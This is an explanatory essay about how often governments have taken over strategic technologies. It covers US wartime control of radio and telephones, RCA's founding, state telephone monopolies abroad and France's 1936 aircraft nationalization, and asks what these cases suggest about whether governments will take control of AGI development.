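# How often states have taken over strategic technologies, and what the record suggests for AI

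## What counts as a state takeover, and what a base rate is

Governments have long wanted control of technologies with military value. To get it, some built the technology themselves, some took it from the firms that owned it, and many left it in private hands and steered it with contracts and licences. In the 2020s, private companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. How often past governments took over the technologies on which their power depended can help estimate how likely a government is to take over the development of AGI.

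The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. His model was the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought a government project might be the better way to build AGI but was not very likely "on the current trajectory", according to *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (Futurism, March 2026).

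Aschenbrenner allowed for literal nationalization, with AI researchers on the military's payroll, but his forecast did not insist on it. He thought it more likely that the companies would have a relationship with the Department of Defense like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or that they would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. Anyone checking the forecast against history therefore has to decide first whether a defence contract counts as a takeover, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

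### Dual-use and strategic technologies

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Reppy's *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* traces the concept to the Cold War, when American policy used it both to keep advanced technology away from hostile states and to help the armed forces make more use of civilian products. European export law still rests on much the same idea. The summary of the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines dual-use items as those, software included, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". The controlled categories include nuclear materials, computers, lasers, navigation and aerospace.

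Ethicists often mean something else by "dual-use". *Concept of Dual Use*, a chapter in a Springer series on ethics, lists three definitions. One covers technologies with both military and civilian uses. The other two contrast beneficial with harmful purposes, where the harm involves weapons of mass destruction or, more broadly, weapons or damage on a large scale. A laboratory method for making a virus more infectious is dual-use in the ethicists' sense even if no army wants it, while a cargo aircraft flown by both airlines and air forces may not be. The military and civilian sense is better for a history of state control because it concerns what governments wanted a technology for.

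"Strategic" is harder to define. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, note that policymakers have argued over the term for decades, and define an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors. The first is importance, meaning the asset's military or economic usefulness. The second is externality, meaning benefits or risks to the country that a single firm or military service will not take into account when it acts alone. The third, which they call "nationalization", measures how far those benefits or risks set one nation against another, and has nothing to do with state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. Rifles and machine guns matter to every army, but Ding and Dafoe leave them out because ordinary markets and existing arms makers supply them well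 enough.

They then describe three ways in which the externality can arise:

- Entry costs may be so high that firms invest too little without state help, as with aircraft engines.
- The benefits may spread across the whole economy, so that no investor collects enough of them, as with American railways in the later nineteenth century.
- An enemy may be able to cut off the supply. The British blockade did this to Germany in the First World War, when it stopped the Chilean nitrates from which Germany made explosives.

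This is a theory of what governments *should* treat as strategic. Counting what governments did requires a simpler definition, under which a technology is strategic if a government believes it will affect the country's military or economic standing against other states. Governments act on this belief even when it is wrong. Ding and Dafoe, for example, find repeated American misjudgments in the rivalry with Japan during the 1980s and 1990s.

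The evidence that a government thought a technology strategic has to come from somewhere other than the takeover, such as budgets, military plans or debates in parliament. If a historian counts a technology as strategic only if the state seized it, the takeover rate will be 100% by definition.

### Six levels of control

State control comes in degrees. The scale below runs from the strongest form to the weakest.

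| Level | Who owns and runs the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State operation | The state runs it with its own staff | The US Navy ran commercial radio stations during the First World War |
| 2. State ownership with contractor operation | The state owns the plant or laboratory; a private firm or university runs it | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory |
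| 3. Mixed company | Private shareholders own at least part of a company in which the state holds shares, board seats or a veto, or whose charter the state wrote | Comsat, the satellite company that the US Congress created in 1962 |
| 4. Direction by contract | A private body does the work; the state pays and sets the goal | Radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the Second World War |
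| 5. Licensed or regulated private ownership | A private firm owns and runs it under special rules | AT&T's American telephone network before 1984 |
| 6. Ordinary private ownership | A private firm owns, runs and sells it under general law | Personal computers in the late 1970s |

AT&T was a regulated monopoly. The state let this private firm be the only supplier across most of the country and in return controlled its prices and duties.

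The scale ranks cases by legal position, which is only a rough guide to power. In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, as the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?* That makes Intel a mixed company, one level above a firm working under a military contract. But a government that pays for a weapon and writes its specification probably has more say over what the firm does next week than a shareholder with a tenth of the stock. The scale works well for comparing one technology across decades, but less well for judging which of two neighbouring cases was under tighter control.

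Another approach is to look at who makes the decisions, regardless of ownership. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, uses a strict test of this kind. An AI project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the finished model, so that it can choose how to use it. Suppose the president receives daily reports on a company's training run and may halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model as it pleases. The project fails the test because the government never acquires the model. A project also fails if the law requires the company to hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but the government had no part in the decision to build it.

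The test gives forecasters the clear yes or no they need, but it groups together arrangements that the six levels separate. The study counts both the Naval Research Laboratory and Livermore as "government labs", although the US Navy owns and runs the first, while the Department of Energy owns the second and a private partner runs it. That difference matters considerably to a private company wondering what the state might do to it, because under contractor operation someone outside the government still employs the scientists and manages the work.

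### Takeover, origination and release

States can reach the same level of control in different ways. A state can own a factory because it built the factory or because it took it from someone, and the two histories are evidence for different predictions.

State takeover is the transfer of ownership or operating control from private hands to the state. It differs from state origination, in which a technology is developed by or for the state from the start and there is no private owner to displace. The atomic bomb is a case of origination, since no company was selling such bombs in 1942. The French aircraft makers were established private companies when the French state began to take them over after 1936. Of these two cases, only the French one resembles the nationalization of an existing AI company.

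The bomb is still a fair precedent for a government that builds its own AGI laboratory, hires the scientists and overtakes the private firms. It tells us less about a government taking control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because the Manhattan Project never had to overcome that kind of resistance. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers both possibilities, and arguments for one are easily mistaken for arguments for the other.

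The forecasting study shows how much the probability of a government-led project can differ from that of nationalization. Its eleven participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, were to imagine that a US developer had built, by 2035, the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the system, but only a 4% chance of nationalization, defined as a project that starts in one private laboratory and finishes in one government laboratory. The probability of a takeover could be somewhat higher than 4%, because the largest share of the 34%, 14 percentage points, went to a government-led consortium of several laboratories, and the study's definition of a consortium allows a nationalized company to be a member. Even so, most of the 34% covers arrangements that don't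 require any owner to lose a company.

A change in the level of state control is also not always a takeover. A private firm that voluntarily signs a defence contract moves from ordinary private ownership to direction by contract. This increases state control, but the firm still owns and runs its plant. The same is true of the Intel stake. A mixed company results from a takeover only if the state acquired a controlling position in a firm that private owners previously controlled.

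The opposite of a takeover is release, in which the state opens a technology it controlled to private ownership or use. A state can allow one without the other. The American government, for example, let civilians use the signals of GPS, its satellite navigation system, but kept the satellites. Aschenbrenner's forecast also includes release. He expected the government to keep the military uses of superintelligence, his term for AI much smarter than humans, and private companies to pursue the civilian uses once the initial danger had passed. He cited nuclear power and the jet airliner as precedents. This part of his forecast can also be checked against what states did.

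### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast about it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome being forecast happened. A forecaster who knows little else about a new case can start from the base rate and adjust for whatever makes the case unusual.

Calculating a base rate is easy, but defining what to count is hard. Suppose a country has had ten strategic technologies. State laboratories developed two of them and kept them. The state seized another from a private owner and ran it, and chartered a new mixed company to develop a fourth. Private firms developed three under military contract, two under special licence, and one with no special control. How often the state "controlled" a strategic technology depends on which of these arrangements count as control.

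| What counts as control | Cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The state took the technology from a private owner | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| The state owned or ran it, however it came to do so | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| The same, plus mixed companies | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The same, plus direction by contract | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The same, plus special licences | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The imaginary country is the same in every row. The denominator can also change. Three of the ten technologies, the two from state laboratories and the one from the chartered company, never had a private owner, so the state could not have taken them from one. Excluding them makes the takeover rate 1 in 7, or about 14%. With so few cases, one disputed classification shifts the rate by ten percentage points or more.

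*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that every dual-use technology that materially altered state power came under government authority "in national security applications". This base rate of 100% depends largely on the final phrase, because any technology that an army buys and uses under its own rules would seem to qualify, whoever owns the company that makes it. Published base rates with stricter tests are lower and vary widely, from 23% to 78% across the five reference classes in the forecasting study.

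Two articles about AI from the same summer also describe much the same events and differ mainly over which of them count as nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, includes equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun". *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and judges that the United States is not close to it, but describes a "soft nationalization" already under way.

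Whether a technology counts as under state control also depends on the date chosen. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane in 1903 as private inventors, but in 1943 American aircraft makers worked overwhelmingly for the armed forces. A count would therefore class the aeroplane as under state control if it used the later date, but not if it used the date of invention.

No single definition will suit every reader, so the useful thing is to record enough about each technology that a reader can apply a different definition and count again. Four facts will do for most purposes:

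- **Who built it first.** This separates origination from takeover, because a state cannot take over what it already had.
- **The highest level of state control it reached.** A peak is harder to miss than a snapshot, and it catches controls that lasted only for a war.
- **Who owned it about 25 years later.** The interval is somewhat arbitrary, but it is long enough to outlast most wars and emergencies, and so to show whether the state held on or let go.
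- **What triggered each change.** If most takeovers followed the outbreak of a war, the overall base rate will be too high for a forecast about peacetime and too low for one about wartime.

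## Radio and telephones, 1912 to 1984

The American government took over a working radio industry in April 1917 and the telephone and telegraph companies in July 1918. By March 1920 private companies were running most of these services again. In nearly every other country the state owned the telephone system, and many states kept theirs until the 1980s or later.

### The Navy's bid for radio

The Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president to close or take control of any radio station in wartime. Woodrow Wilson invoked it on 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations into its own network and closed the rest (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013). Amateurs had to lower their aerials and seal their transmitters.

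Naval control also freed manufacturers from patent disputes that had held the industry back. Several companies owned patents on parts of the vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals, and none could build the best version without infringing the others' patents. Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior civilian official in the Navy Department, promised to cover manufacturers against patent claims, so they could all use one another's inventions for the rest of the war.

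Naval officers also worried about foreign ownership of the industry. By 1912 the only important radio operator in the country was American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, and Britain already dominated the undersea telegraph cables. The naval historian Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, reports that the US Shipping Board asked American Marconi during the war to swear that Americans owned more than half of its stock, but the company couldn't do so.

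Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, wanted the Navy to keep control of radio permanently. In December 1916, before the United States entered the war, Congressman Joshua Alexander introduced a bill that would have let the Navy carry commercial messages and buy any coastal station whose owner wanted to sell. Daniels wanted Congress to go further, buying every commercial station within two years and licensing no new ones. The bill died in committee, but Daniels used the war to buy much of what it would have given him. The Navy bought the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and the coastal stations of American Marconi, and it persuaded the Shipping Board to buy the radio sets on American merchant ships.

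Alexander introduced a new bill on 21 November 1918, ten days after the armistice, to make naval control permanent. (Howeth treats this bill and the earlier one as the same, but Janson and Yoo treat them as separate.) By then the Navy's purchases had drawn opposition. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of spending public money on radio equipment after the committee had refused to approve a bill for that purpose. The Marconi company led the opposition, as it had in 1917, and the Navy was also quarrelling with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department, which each wanted control of radio. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside. Congress then forbade the Navy to buy any more radio companies, and one member called for Daniels's impeachment.

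The committee that shelved the bill in January belonged to the outgoing Congress, and Alexander himself chaired it. The Republicans' recent victory in both houses therefore can't fully explain the bill's defeat. Howeth gives them much of the credit because they favoured private industry.

### From the alternator to RCA

After the vote, most naval officers gave up on government ownership and began working to establish a strong private company under American control. Their opportunity came when General Electric (GE) was about to sell Alexanderson alternators to British Marconi, which wanted exclusive use of them. The alternators generated continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean reliably. According to Howeth's chapter *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963), Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 transmitters and, when GE held out for royalties, added another $1 million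 towards GE's development costs.

Commander Hooper, a radio officer in the Navy Department, heard of the talks and raised the alarm. Roosevelt, who was acting secretary while Daniels was in Europe, asked GE on 4 April 1919 to consult the Navy before it signed anything. On 7 and 8 April Hooper and Rear Admiral Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met GE's directors in New York. Bullard argued that the sale would hand Britain a monopoly of world communications. The directors answered that they had spent over $1 million on the machine, that they owed their shareholders a return, and that no American company could buy it. After further appeals to their patriotism, they voted to end the talks with Marconi.

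Bullard also told Owen Young, GE's lead negotiator, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. The evidence that Wilson wanted this is thin. Howeth says that Wilson, on a drive in Paris, asked his physician to remind him of an important message for Young. But nobody examined Wilson's role until 1929, by which time both he and Bullard were dead.

GE now had an expensive machine and no customer. Hooper and Bullard suggested that it set up its own international radio service, and Young replied that this would work only if the government chartered the company as a monopoly. By the end of May, a GE lawyer and a naval officer had drafted an agreement. The Navy would urge Congress to grant a monopoly of long-distance radio, the two sides would share patents, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings. When Daniels came home, he saw value in the plan but was uneasy about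 creating a monopoly. He still preferred government ownership, so he put off signing until he had spoken to colleagues in the cabinet and Congress. GE's board decided to go ahead without him.

GE next sought to buy out American Marconi's British shareholders. Hooper had already told Edward Nally, who ran the company, that its American directors were blameless but that foreign control had to end. Young offered Nally a place in the new firm, and in the summer Nally sailed to England with GE's patent lawyer for negotiations that took two months. According to Howeth, the British directors' belief that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations on American soil did the most to help the deal. On 5 September they sold GE 364,826 shares.

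GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in Delaware on 17 October 1919, and a month later RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. Its articles of incorporation contained three clauses that mattered to the government:

- Only American citizens could be directors or officers.
- Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20% of the stock.
- The government could take part in running the company to whatever extent the directors thought advisable.

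Under the last of these, the board invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. He approved Bullard in January 1920, who attended 29 of the next 32 meetings. The limit on foreign ownership outlived the arrangement, because the Radio Act of 1927 and the Communications Act of 1934 applied the same one-fifth ceiling to all companies holding radio licences.

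Patents were still an obstacle, because with the wartime protection gone, nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube without other firms' permission. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to GE and the telephone company AT&T, appealing for a remedy. On 1 July the two companies agreed to license each other's patents, and AT&T bought a million RCA shares for $2.5 million. The United Fruit Company, which held radio patents through a subsidiary, joined in March 1921. Westinghouse, GE's main rival, followed in June in return for two million shares and 40% of the manufacturing. Radio Broadcast, a magazine of the period, reported that RCA controlled about 2,000 patents by the time the Federal Trade Commission investigated.

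### Was RCA a takeover?

The shares in American Marconi passed from British investors to American ones, and the government bought none. Bullard attended RCA's board meetings, which might qualify RCA as a mixed company, but he was there by invitation, and the directors decided how much say the government would have.

RCA's later conduct also suggests that the Navy had little control over it. The company refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who did not take its equipment or maintenance service. It wanted to use more than 140 government patents but would not license its own in return. By January 1921 Hooper was complaining to Young that RCA's staff were trying to dictate what equipment the Navy could have. Within a few years of RCA's founding, Young said he knew of no department in Washington able to speak with authority on radio. In 1923 the Federal Trade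 Commission concluded that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry, as Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported. The commission later issued a complaint against RCA and seven other companies.

The affair is probably best described as a forced transfer from British to American ownership rather than a purely private deal, though it left RCA a private company. The British owners had wanted to keep the business, but they sold it to a buyer the Navy had recruited, partly because they feared a law that Congress never passed. *A Short History of Radio*, a newspaper item of the time, reports that GE's president, Gerard Swope, answered the commission's charges by saying that GE "was induced" to take the lead in reorganizing American Marconi. GE had a motive to stress this pressure because it was accused of monopoly, but Howeth's account of the April meetings supports Swope's claim.

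The real takeover of radio began in 1917, when the United States declared war, and ended for most of the industry on 1 March 1920. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought. Congress let it carry commercial messages from its own stations wherever private service was lacking, at first for two years and from 1927 permanently.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

The security case for taking over the telephones was weaker than for radio. Telephone wires didn't interfere with one another as radio stations did, and no foreign company controlled them. Captain Todd, who directed naval communications during the war and favoured government ownership of radio, made the point about interference himself and added that the wire companies were more cooperative. In May 1916 the Navy ran all communication between its bases and ships over AT&T's network for three days without owning any of it.

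Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted the government to take over the telephones since 1913. Janson and Yoo describe how the war gave him the opportunity. A resolution for permanent government operation made no progress in January 1918, but in June its sponsor introduced a version limited to the war. Burleson warned of spies and of a strike by telegraph operators. The House committee heard only three witnesses, all cabinet members known to support government ownership. After Wilson endorsed the measure, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4.

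On 16 July Wilson signed the resolution, which allowed him to take control of the wires whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence, until a peace treaty was ratified. He had assured Congress that he would use the power only if the telegraph operators struck. The union had already called off the strike it had planned for 8 July, but on 22 July Wilson still proclaimed the takeover, effective at the end of the month. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified it. The timing supports that judgment, since Wilson took over radio on the first day of the war but waited almost sixteen months to take over the telephones.

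The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered all the companies' officers and employees to stay in their jobs. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government also gave AT&T generous financial terms. It guaranteed the company's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes, promised to keep its property in repair and bore any losses. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, had worried about raising capital under government control, but the head of Western Union told him, "It's your salvation," because the government would be able to raise his rates.

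In November 1918 the government also took over the undersea cables, and Burleson ordered the Commercial Cable Company to merge its operations with those of Western Union, its main rival. When the company's owners refused, he stripped them and the directors of all authority and put a member of the operating board in charge.

The takeover is therefore hard to place on a scale of control. The state was legally operating the telephones, but in practice it had rented them from their owners and hired the owners' managers to run them. Janson and Yoo describe this as more like a change in management than in ownership, though even that slightly overstates what happened at AT&T, where the managers hardly changed.

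### Rates, losses and the return of the wires

Supporters of public ownership had promised cheaper telephones. Four weeks after taking over, Burleson introduced an installation fee of $5 to $15, which AT&T had wanted for years. He cut it to $3.50 after the armistice but raised long-distance rates by 20% in January 1919 and approved higher local rates in March. The increases totaled about $50 million. Ten states won injunctions against some of them, but the Supreme Court ruled eight to one on 2 June 1919 that the war power covered even local telephone rates.

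The system lost money anyway, and the Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million. Opponents blamed government management, but AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wanted the company back and had no reason to defend Burleson, but he came close to doing so when he told Congress that the government lost money because rates had not risen as fast as costs.

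By the summer of 1919 almost nobody still wanted the arrangement:

- **The companies** asked Congress for their property back in May.
- **The state commissions**, which had set telephone rates in most states before the war, had just lost that power in the Supreme Court.
- **The unions** had found it harder to win wage increases from the government than from private employers, and Burleson held that no one had a right to strike against the state.
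- **Subscribers** were paying more.

Congressman Aswell, who had sponsored the resolution, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. The House and Senate voted on 27 June to return the wires, and the Post Office gave them up at midnight on 31 July. The end of the war was only part of the reason for their return. The war had supplied the legal excuse for control, and the resolution would have expired with the peace treaty in any case. But Burleson wanted to keep the wires, and he might have found allies if he had cut rates and satisfied the unions. The railways, which the government had also taken, stayed under federal control seven months longer, with support from their unions and owners.

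### State monopolies abroad

Britain reached public ownership through the telegraph. The Post Office took over the country's inland telegraph in 1870, and ten years later a court held that a telephone was legally a telegraph. As Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* explains, private telephone companies could from then on operate only under Post Office licences. The Post Office bought out the last large one, the National Telephone Company, in 1912. (Janson and Yoo give 1911, the year in which the company's licence ran out.)

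The British state took over a working private telephone company in peacetime and kept control for more than seventy years. Janson and Yoo report two motives: the Post Office's fear of losing revenue and businesses' complaints about private service. The case is correctly counted as state control of a strategic technology, but because neither motive was national security, it should carry little weight in a forecast of takeovers on security grounds.

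Other governments already owned their telephone systems or soon would. According to Janson and Yoo, the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned system in 1913. They quote the economic historian Robert Millward, who says that public ownership of a single national network was the rule in Europe by 1950. Japan is a case of state origination, since its government opened the country's first public telephone service in 1890 and had no large private company to displace. The government ran the network through a ministry and, from 1952, through a public corporation, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT).

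### AT&T as a regulated monopoly

In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust case by promising to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in Western Union and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast dates the American model to this agreement, which it says made AT&T a regulated private monopoly. But the promises were meant to restrain a monopoly, and Janson and Yoo think they worked better than historians usually acknowledge.

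Janson and Yoo give Burleson much of the responsibility for AT&T's growing dominance. He considered competition between telephone companies wasteful, told the companies to unify their systems and approved 34 mergers between competitors in a single year. AT&T's share of American telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo dispute the usual explanation, which is that the telephone is a natural monopoly, a business in which one large supplier is cheaper than several small ones. They argue that this was not true in the age of manual switchboards, when an operator could reach only about 10,000 lines. A big city therefore needed many exchanges with costly cables between them, and in government figures for 1916 the running cost per telephone rose with the size of the company.

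Their evidence on costs is good, but it is less clear that one year of government control did so much by itself. Burleson had also asked Congress to let regulators approve telephone mergers that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Congress allowed this in 1921, which probably mattered more than the 34 mergers he approved in office.

The Communications Act of 1934 completed the system by creating the Federal Communications Commission to oversee interstate telephone rates and radio licences, while the states kept regulating local service. The act also preserved the president's power to take over radio stations in war or national emergency, with compensation for their owners. An antitrust settlement in 1956 largely confined AT&T to its regulated telephone business.

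The regulated monopoly ended in another antitrust case, which the Justice Department filed in 1974. In 1981 the Defense Department, which relied on one integrated network, urged the Justice Department to drop the suit, but the Justice Department persisted. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance, manufacturing and research businesses. The government had broken up a private company that its own military considered strategic in order to increase competition.

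Britain and Japan were giving up public ownership at the same time. The British government separated British Telecom from the Post Office in 1981, sold just over half of the shares in November 1984 and sold the rest in 1991 and 1993, leaving British Telecom a regulated private company. Until 1997 the government also kept a special share with certain veto rights. Japan turned NTT into a company in 1985 and began to sell shares soon afterwards, but the law required the state to keep at least a third, so NTT's ownership remained mixed.

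### Why the United States was different

Congress considered government ownership of the telegraph many times, which is hard to reconcile with the familiar explanation that Americans disliked state ownership. In 1866 it gave the government a five-year option to buy every telegraph line in the country. President Grant recommended uniting the telegraph with the Post Office. By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a postal telegraph, and committees had reported favourably on the idea sixteen times. Historians disagree about opinion outside government. Janson and Yoo find that the press was mostly hostile to Burleson's plans, but IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), reviewing a book by the historian Richard John, describes growing public support for government ownership of the telephone in the years before the takeover.

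Janson and Yoo put more weight on money and technical change. The telephone network needed constant investment. Each new telephone cost about $150, and AT&T installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919, for a total of about $25 million. Buying the network would have cost far more. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a memorandum written during the war, valued the property of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and named the expense as the main public objection to keeping it. Cost must have mattered in 1919, but European governments paid for the same technology, so cost alone can't explain why the network stayed private in only one major country.

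The earliest difference between Britain and the United States seems the most important. Britain's Post Office already owned the telegraph when the telephone arrived, so it had the legal authority to license telephone companies and telegraph revenue to protect from them. The American Post Office had neither, because Congress was divided in 1871 and 1872 between a government telegraph and a single privileged private company, and enacted no plan. An American postmaster general who wanted to take over the telephones had to persuade Congress to buy an industry in which his department had no stake.

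The 1918 takeover helps explain why the exception lasted, but it came too late to explain how the exception began. John and Laborie add that the Signal Corps project, a military telephone effort during the same war, improved the reputation of private management and so weakened the case for government ownership. Proposals to bring back public ownership of the telephone continued in the 1920s, but none won much support.

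## French aircraft and arms makers after 1936

The French aircraft industry is a better precedent than Britain's telephones for a peacetime takeover on security grounds. From 1936, as Germany rearmed, the French government took control of most of the private companies that built airframes (aircraft without their engines), along with several arms works. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990) reconstructs the episode from archives and interviews.

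These companies had private owners but depended on the state. The army had been their main customer since before 1914, and in the 1920s the government spread its orders among many of them to keep spare capacity for another war. By the end of that decade at least 23 French companies were still building airframes. From 1928 air ministers pressed them to merge, with little success.

### The law of 11 August 1936

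The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radical Party, won the 1936 elections on a programme that included nationalizing the war industries. On 20 July, the British foreign secretary told the House of Commons that the Chamber of Deputies had already passed the nationalization bill and that the Senate would debate it that week (Hansard, 1936).

The law allowed the government to expropriate, wholly or in part, businesses that made or traded in war material. The Senate added a deadline of 31 March 1937 and a ceiling on the total cost. Within those limits, each defence ministry could choose what to take. The Naval Ministry took two minor firms and left the shipbuilders alone. The War Ministry took nine munitions firms and ran them as state arsenals. Its acquisitions included Schneider's gun shops at Le Creusot and Renault's tank workshop near Paris.

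Pierre Cot, the air minister, went much further. He reorganized about 80% of the airframe sector into five national companies, each based in one region, and added a sixth in Toulouse in 1937.

| National company | Region | Where its factories came from | Early head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCAN | North | Potez, CAMS, Les Mureaux, Amiot, Bréguet | Henry Potez |
| SNCASO | South-west | Bloch, Blériot, Lioré et Olivier and others | Marcel Bloch |
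| SNCASE | South-east | Lioré et Olivier, Potez, Romano and others | Louis Arène |
| SNCAO | West | Bréguet, Loire, Nieuport | Marius Olive |
| SNCAC | Centre | Farman, Hanriot | Outhenin-Chalandre |
| SNCAM | Toulouse | Dewoitine | Émile Dewoitine |

Some names appear twice because Cot nationalized factories rather than whole firms. Louis Bréguet and Félix Amiot, for example, lost plants to the national companies but kept manufacturing privately with what they had left.

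The state was to hold two-thirds of the shares in the national companies, and private investors the rest. Cot had wanted 400 million francs for compensation but got 270 million, and part-ownership made the money go further. His ministry also lacked the engineers to run the industry itself. The state still controlled the boards and could hire and fire the top managers, far more power than the United States acquired with its 10% stake in Intel.

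### What the owners got

The owners received compensation for their factories, and those whom Cot wanted to keep did very well. Their property was estimated at 65 million francs for Potez, the industry's most successful manufacturer, and 27.3 million for Bloch. Potez insisted on immediate payment and was the only builder paid before the government devalued the franc in September 1936.

Both men then ran national companies on salaries of 300,000 francs a year. They also kept ownership of their design offices and leased them to the companies. The state had exclusive rights to the offices' prototypes, but paid the designers a percentage on every aircraft built from them, plus a royalty on aircraft carrying their trademark. Cot later capped the trademark royalty at a million francs a year. Some senators complained that the ministry had given away too much for too little control.

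Most owners put up little resistance. Cot had predicted that they would rather go "with a smile and a future" than without either, and their trade association met twice in July 1936 without agreeing on whether to fight. The one owner who refused, Pierre Latécoère in Toulouse, kept his company. His workers occupied the plant in April 1937 to demand that the state take it over. Cot settled the dispute by letting them move to the new national company in the same city, and 549 of the 807 employees did. The state had the power to expropriate throughout these negotiations, but for the leading builders the takeover was closer to a purchase on generous terms.

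Most engine makers stayed private, largely because they were too expensive to buy. The shares of Gnôme-et-Rhône, the biggest, were worth 231 million francs, which would have used most of Cot's budget. There was also less to reorganize, since the sector had only five main firms and they exported far more than the airframe builders did. Cot bought minority stakes in Gnôme-et-Rhône and Hispano-Suiza, enough to put representatives of the Air and Finance ministries on each board. He nationalized only one engine company, Lorraine, which had about a tenth of the market.

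### Why the government did it

Distrust of arms profits was probably the main reason parliament passed the law. People were still bitter about profiteering in the First World War, and veterans' associations called private arms makers "merchants of death". Even centre-right politicians accepted nationalization if it was limited to the arms industry. This distrust explains much less about how Cot used the law, since Potez and Bloch stood to earn so much from it.

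The Popular Front's programme gave nationalization a parliamentary majority and set its timing, but the coalition's parties disagreed about how far to go. Many Socialists wanted to nationalize railways, mines, insurance and some banks as well. The Communists sided with the Radicals in limiting nationalization to defence, partly because they feared frightening the middle class. The strikes of May and June 1936, which began in aircraft factories, became another argument for nationalization. Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, told the Chamber that the strikes had spread in private firms doing defence work but had not reached the state arsenals.

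Rearmament made the matter urgent, and Cot planned a fleet of 2,400 aircraft by June 1940. But the government did not yet prioritize rearmament in its spending. In 1937 the air force received a sixth of the French defence budget, while the Royal Air Force received a third of Britain's. Nationalization was partly a substitute for money. Cot later explained that he used the nationalization law because he had too few funds to reform the industry with incentives.

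The aircraft industry's fragmentation best explains why the state took over so much of it. The Naval Ministry could use the same law, under the same government and facing the same German threat, yet it took over almost nothing. State engineers already supervised the private shipyards closely, whereas years of pressure on the airframe builders had failed. Cot had alternatives. A 1935 decree let the government use defence contracts to force mergers, but he thought this too similar to what his predecessors had tried. The British were paying car makers to build aircraft, but French car makers were even more independent than the aircraft firms, and Cot had little to offer them. *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939* similarly concludes that the state had to become a manufacturer and a banker because private enterprise had plainly failed.

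### Output from 1936 to 1940

Deliveries fell in the first full year of nationalization and then stayed low for most of another. The steep rise came in 1939.

| Period | Military aircraft delivered | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 569 | about 47 |
| 1937 | 418 | about 35 |
| November 1938 | 41 | 41 |
| May 1939 | 176 | 176 |
| August 1939 | nearly 300 | nearly 300 |

The 1937 total of 418 aircraft understates how well French factories did that year, because 226 were bombers, which take more work to build than fighters. Even so, German factories were building aircraft at six times the French rate by the end of the year.

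Guy La Chambre replaced Cot in January 1938. In March, three days after Germany annexed Austria, a council of senior officials and officers approved his Plan V, which called for 2,617 front-line aircraft and 2,122 in reserve. The air budget rose from 3.9 billion francs in 1937 to 6.7 billion in 1938. Spending on new plant and equipment was only 116 million francs in 1937, but the ministry had distributed more than 2.3 billion for this purpose by September 1939 and 4 billion by June 1940.

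The expansion continued into the war. The industry employed about 58,000 people in 1938, 171,000 in January 1940 and 250,000 by June. Gnôme-et-Rhône raised its output from 300 engines a month at the end of 1938 to 600 in May 1940. In September 1939 officials set a target of 1,600 airframes a month by the following June. La Chambre himself doubted that the industry could meet it, and production was still well short of it when France fell.

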